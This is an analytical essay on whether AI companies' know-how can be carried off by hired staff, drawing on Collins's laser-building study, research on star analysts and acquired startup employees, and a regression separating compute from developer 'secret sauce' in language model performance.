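For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between them. Four of the twelve main transfers of information he traced involved someone moving for a long period.

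Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. Someone building a laser from the diagram alone would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even successful builders did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and a fourth had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

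Some scientists deliberately withheld information. One at the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contained enough to show that the authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. The study therefore can't show how much of the missing knowledge was impossible to write down and how much the builders kept to themselves. One later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

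A training program is easier to copy than a laser. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Copied software starts out identical to the original, so more of an AI company's know-how can be transferred as files. But AI companies have less access to each other than the laser laboratories did. In Collins's study, the most advanced British laboratory was also the most helpful, because it had little to fear from the universities that came to it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and don't let rivals observe their training runs, so companies trying to catch up hire their staff instead.

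Collins later concluded that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person, according to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book. If so, a researcher who leaves would take only part of it, and that part would gradually go out of date.

### Star analysts who changed banks

To measure what people lose when they change employers, researchers need a field where outsiders regularly rate individuals, such as stock analysis. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in an industry, based on a survey of investment managers. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the rankings in 1996.

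Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that star employees who switched banks performed about 20% worse on average and had not recovered five years later, though results varied widely.

| Kind of move | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | One of the largest declines |
| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline for two years |
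| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| Alone | One of the largest declines |
| With colleagues | No significant decline |

The advantage of moving with colleagues supports the idea that a star's performance depends partly on the team. But those moves were not random, and an analyst who can persuade a whole group to come along may be unusually good or may have negotiated better conditions. Moving together also does not guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people with him to County NatWest, but most of the stars had left within two years.

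Rankings are also an imperfect measure of ability. Investment managers vote for the analysts who have helped them most, and a bank with a strong sales team puts its analysts in contact with more managers. Some of the decline may have come from analysts reaching fewer managers.

About 36% of the stars left their new bank within three years, and about 65% had left within five. Groysberg and colleagues also describe a hiring spree rather like Meta's. In 1987 Prudential Securities set out to become a leading investment bank and hired 12 star analysts and 30 senior bankers in five months, at the highest pay on Wall Street. It soon ran up losses, and by the following year it had stopped hiring analysts and fired a quarter of its new stars.

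### Staff who come with an acquisition

*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census records to measure retention after 3,700 acquisitions of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011. It compares 230,000 people who joined the buyers through these acquisitions with 1.6 million ordinary hires who joined the same buyers in the same years, matched by pay, age and gender.

After a year, the buyers still employed 66% of the acquired workers and 88% of the ordinary hires. Kim left out the roughly 10% of startup staff who never properly joined the buyer, and counting them would lower the 66% to about 60%. The gap between the two groups narrowed in later years, as the people who fitted in worst had already left.

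Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most startup employees have no say in who buys the company. To test this, Kim calculated how often each company's former employees had gone on to work for young companies. Acquired workers were more likely to leave if this rate was higher at their startup than at the buyer, but ordinary hires who made the same kind of move were not. The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, so layoffs may account for part of the gap.

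The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, finds a smaller gap for people who had worked at the startup longer, for teams whose founders stayed, and for startups that the buyer ran as separate units. All three conditions help preserve working relationships.

*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found the same pattern in more than 30 million resumes. Acquired staff left at a much higher rate than similar people hired directly. The gap was larger for senior employees and people with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in crucial executive, technical and sales jobs. Buyers therefore tend to lose the people they probably wanted most. Stuart gives two likely reasons in Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?* People who chose a startup may not suit a large company, and a payout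 for their shares makes it easier to quit.

Kim's explanation applies less well to license-and-hire deals, because each person has to accept a new job, but the payouts are just as large. Amazon lost many of Adept's people even though it had given them their own laboratory under their old chief executive, the kind of arrangement Kim associates with better retention.

### How much banks resemble AI laboratories

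Analysts work more independently than people who train models. An analyst who changes banks keeps covering the same industry, usually from the same city, and can still read the same company accounts. A researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to the company's computing cluster, training code and data, so the initial drop in productivity could well be larger than 20%.

But the new employer may gain even if the researcher does worse after moving. The bank studies measure the star's own performance, not how much an analyst's new colleagues learned. Analysts probably had nothing to teach that was comparable to showing a whole company how to build a reasoning model. Most of Meta's first recruits had worked on such models, and Meta had none. They may have contributed more by teaching Meta's existing staff than through their own work.

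It is also hard to say whether those recruits moved to a stronger or weaker organization, because Meta had a great many chips but poorer methods than OpenAI or Google. Even if their performance fell for two years, as it did for analysts who moved between similar banks, Meta still released Muse Spark about nine months after it founded their division, and Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, about six months after that.

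Kim's startup employees also differ from AI researchers in other respects. Most were ordinary staff, whereas a well-known AI researcher has a large share package as a reason to stay and frequent offers from competitors as a reason to leave. The studies are a good guide to the direction of these effects: people lose something when they move, they lose less if they move together, and senior people are hard to keep. The percentages probably don't apply to AI researchers.

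### A regression for the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure organizational know-how from the models themselves. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, then fitted this equation:

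ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν, the developer's "secret sauce", is the same for all of that developer's models. The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 30% to about 49%, but a score of 80% only to 90%.

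Dividing any of the other effects by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 between the first and last periods, equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)), so developers in late 2024 could match an earlier model's score with less than a seventh of the compute. The best developers were about 61 times as efficient as small ones. Individual models varied almost as much. Even after accounting for their developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

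Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance and the developer about 14%. Shared progress accounts for around 7%, and the other 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%.

Mertens and colleagues then compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early data, with GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Below the frontier, they compared two models with similar modest scores, Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B.

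| Change in log-odds due to | At the frontier | Below the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which is more than enough to explain its higher score. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier frontier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to scale. Below the frontier, Minitron scored slightly better than Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and the reduction came about equally from shared progress and the developer's own methods. By this account, know-how mostly helps companies make small models with less compute, and developers without enough compute will fall behind at the frontier.

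### Can scale and know-how be separated?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. Even a large error would not change their conclusion. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5 points. They also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was estimated, and scale remained the main driver.

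The estimates of secret sauce at the leading companies are much less certain. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69. Within one standard error, OpenAI could be anywhere from 1.4 to 79 times as efficient as a small developer. The figures for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain, because the data include few of their models.

The results also depend on which models are compared. The coefficients imply that OpenAI was about twice as efficient as Meta in the full sample, but about 31 times as efficient in the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute. That subsample has only 61 models, so the larger figure is unreliable. But with estimates this far apart, the study can't rule out a big advantage in know-how at the frontier.

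Scale explains so much of the industry's progress over the years partly because compute at the frontier grew 5,000-fold, far more than any difference in methods could offset. But a wealthy follower may have half as many chips as the leader, or just as many. The study estimates that doubling compute adds only 0.24 to the log-odds, while a tenfold advantage in efficiency adds 0.79. For such a company, methods could easily matter more than chips.

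Know-how is also hard to separate from compute, because it may determine how much compute a company can use. If two developers have identical clusters, but one can keep a very large training run stable while the other has to stop at a tenth of the size, their models would differ by 0.79 in log-odds. The regression would attribute that whole difference to scale, even though it came from skill. Conversely, a company with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better methods, in which case some of its apparent advantage in know-how comes from compute.

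A lack of know-how may have limited how well OpenAI used its chips. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

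The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused computing power. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim it is definitely true. If it is right, one of the most experienced teams in the world had the chips for larger models long before it knew how to train them. In an analysis like that of Mertens and colleagues, much of the later improvement would appear as an effect of scale, though better methods may also have contributed directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks greater efficiency, rather than more compute, accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

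The study also leaves out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In the eleven months after o3, the best score on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models rose by only about 11 points. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, but researchers had to work out how to do it. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

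The evidence strongly supports the finding that followers need a great deal of compute, but not the claim that know-how matters little at the frontier. A company needs a lot of know-how to turn its chips into a frontier model.

### How fast methods spread

If competitors learn a company's methods within months, those methods can't protect its lead for long. The sevenfold gain in shared efficiency shows that much of this know-how spreads. Almost all of that gain came by the first half of 2024, and the estimates show no further improvement over the next three quarters. Developers may have become more secretive, or they may have moved their best ideas into reasoning models, which the study excludes.

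The ability to build reasoning models spread unevenly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, and published both its method and the model's weights. Meta still had no competitive reasoning model that spring, and did not release one until April 2026, after hiring people who had built them elsewhere. Similarly, the laboratories in Collins's study learned from published articles that the laser worked, but they needed someone who had already made one to build their own.

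Even a leading developer may have needed more than a year to get the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

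Secrets have not lasted long among the leading companies. On Epoch AI's list, the record passed from Google to OpenAI in April 2025, back to Google that November, and to OpenAI again 23 days later. But no other company set a record between March 2025 and March 2026. Methods seem to have spread fast enough to keep Google and OpenAI level, but too slowly for a third company to catch up.

Unpublished methods probably spread between companies mainly through staff moves, and most of the people leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Other companies can also become central to AI hiring. Li and colleagues found that in an average year, 3.6% of US companies outside the most central tenth of the AI hiring network moved into that tenth, compared with 1.1% in the network for other workers.

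Open-weight models give other companies a working design to build on. Thinking Machines based Inkling on DeepSeek's architecture, and DeepSeek had started from Meta's Llama. These releases usually leave out the training data, the failed experiments and the reasons for the design, so they save a newcomer more work on its current model than on its next one.

Know-how can also spread through the use of models. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) argues that an AI laboratory's staff build some of their tacit knowledge into its models, which then make it available to customers everywhere. A follower that rents a good coding agent therefore gets a little of its competitor's engineering experience. But the agent comes without knowledge of the follower's own systems, so the follower's staff still have to supply that context and learn how to use the agent.
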